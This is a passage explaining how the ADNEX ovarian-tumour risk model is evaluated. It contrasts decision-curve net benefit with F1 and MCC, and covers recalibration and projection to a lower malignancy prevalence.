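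The gain of 0.014 can be translated into operations and missed cancers, though it looks tiny next to an F1 of 0.82. Compared with advanced surgery for everyone, ADNEX spares 296 women a needless advanced operation and misses 20 cancers. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine needless operations, the 20 missed cancers offset 180 of the spared operations, leaving a net 116, or 13 per 100 women. A hospital can discuss whether this is worth the effort of using the model.

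The calibration results show 23% more cancers than the model predicted, so its predicted risks were too low. Van Calster and colleagues corrected this by refitting the risks to the same 894 women. At the 10% threshold, the recalibrated model finds 13 more cancers and raises 105 more false alarms, about eight for each extra cancer, just within the nine that the threshold allows. Net benefit stays almost the same, at 0.444. But F1 falls from 0.82 to 0.76 and the MCC from 0.63 to 0.48, so a team that chose between the two versions by F1 would keep the one that underestimates risk.

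Cabitza and colleagues also suggest projecting results to other plausible prevalences. In an earlier study of ovarian tumours, 10% of patients at hospitals without a specialist cancer unit had a malignant tumour. At that prevalence, with the same recall and specificity, ADNEX would have an F1 of 0.37. Its net benefit would be 0.060, compared with 0 for giving everyone advanced surgery. The model would therefore be more useful than in the original test, despite the much lower F1. The projection is probably somewhat optimistic, because the models in that earlier study ranked patients less well at such hospitals.
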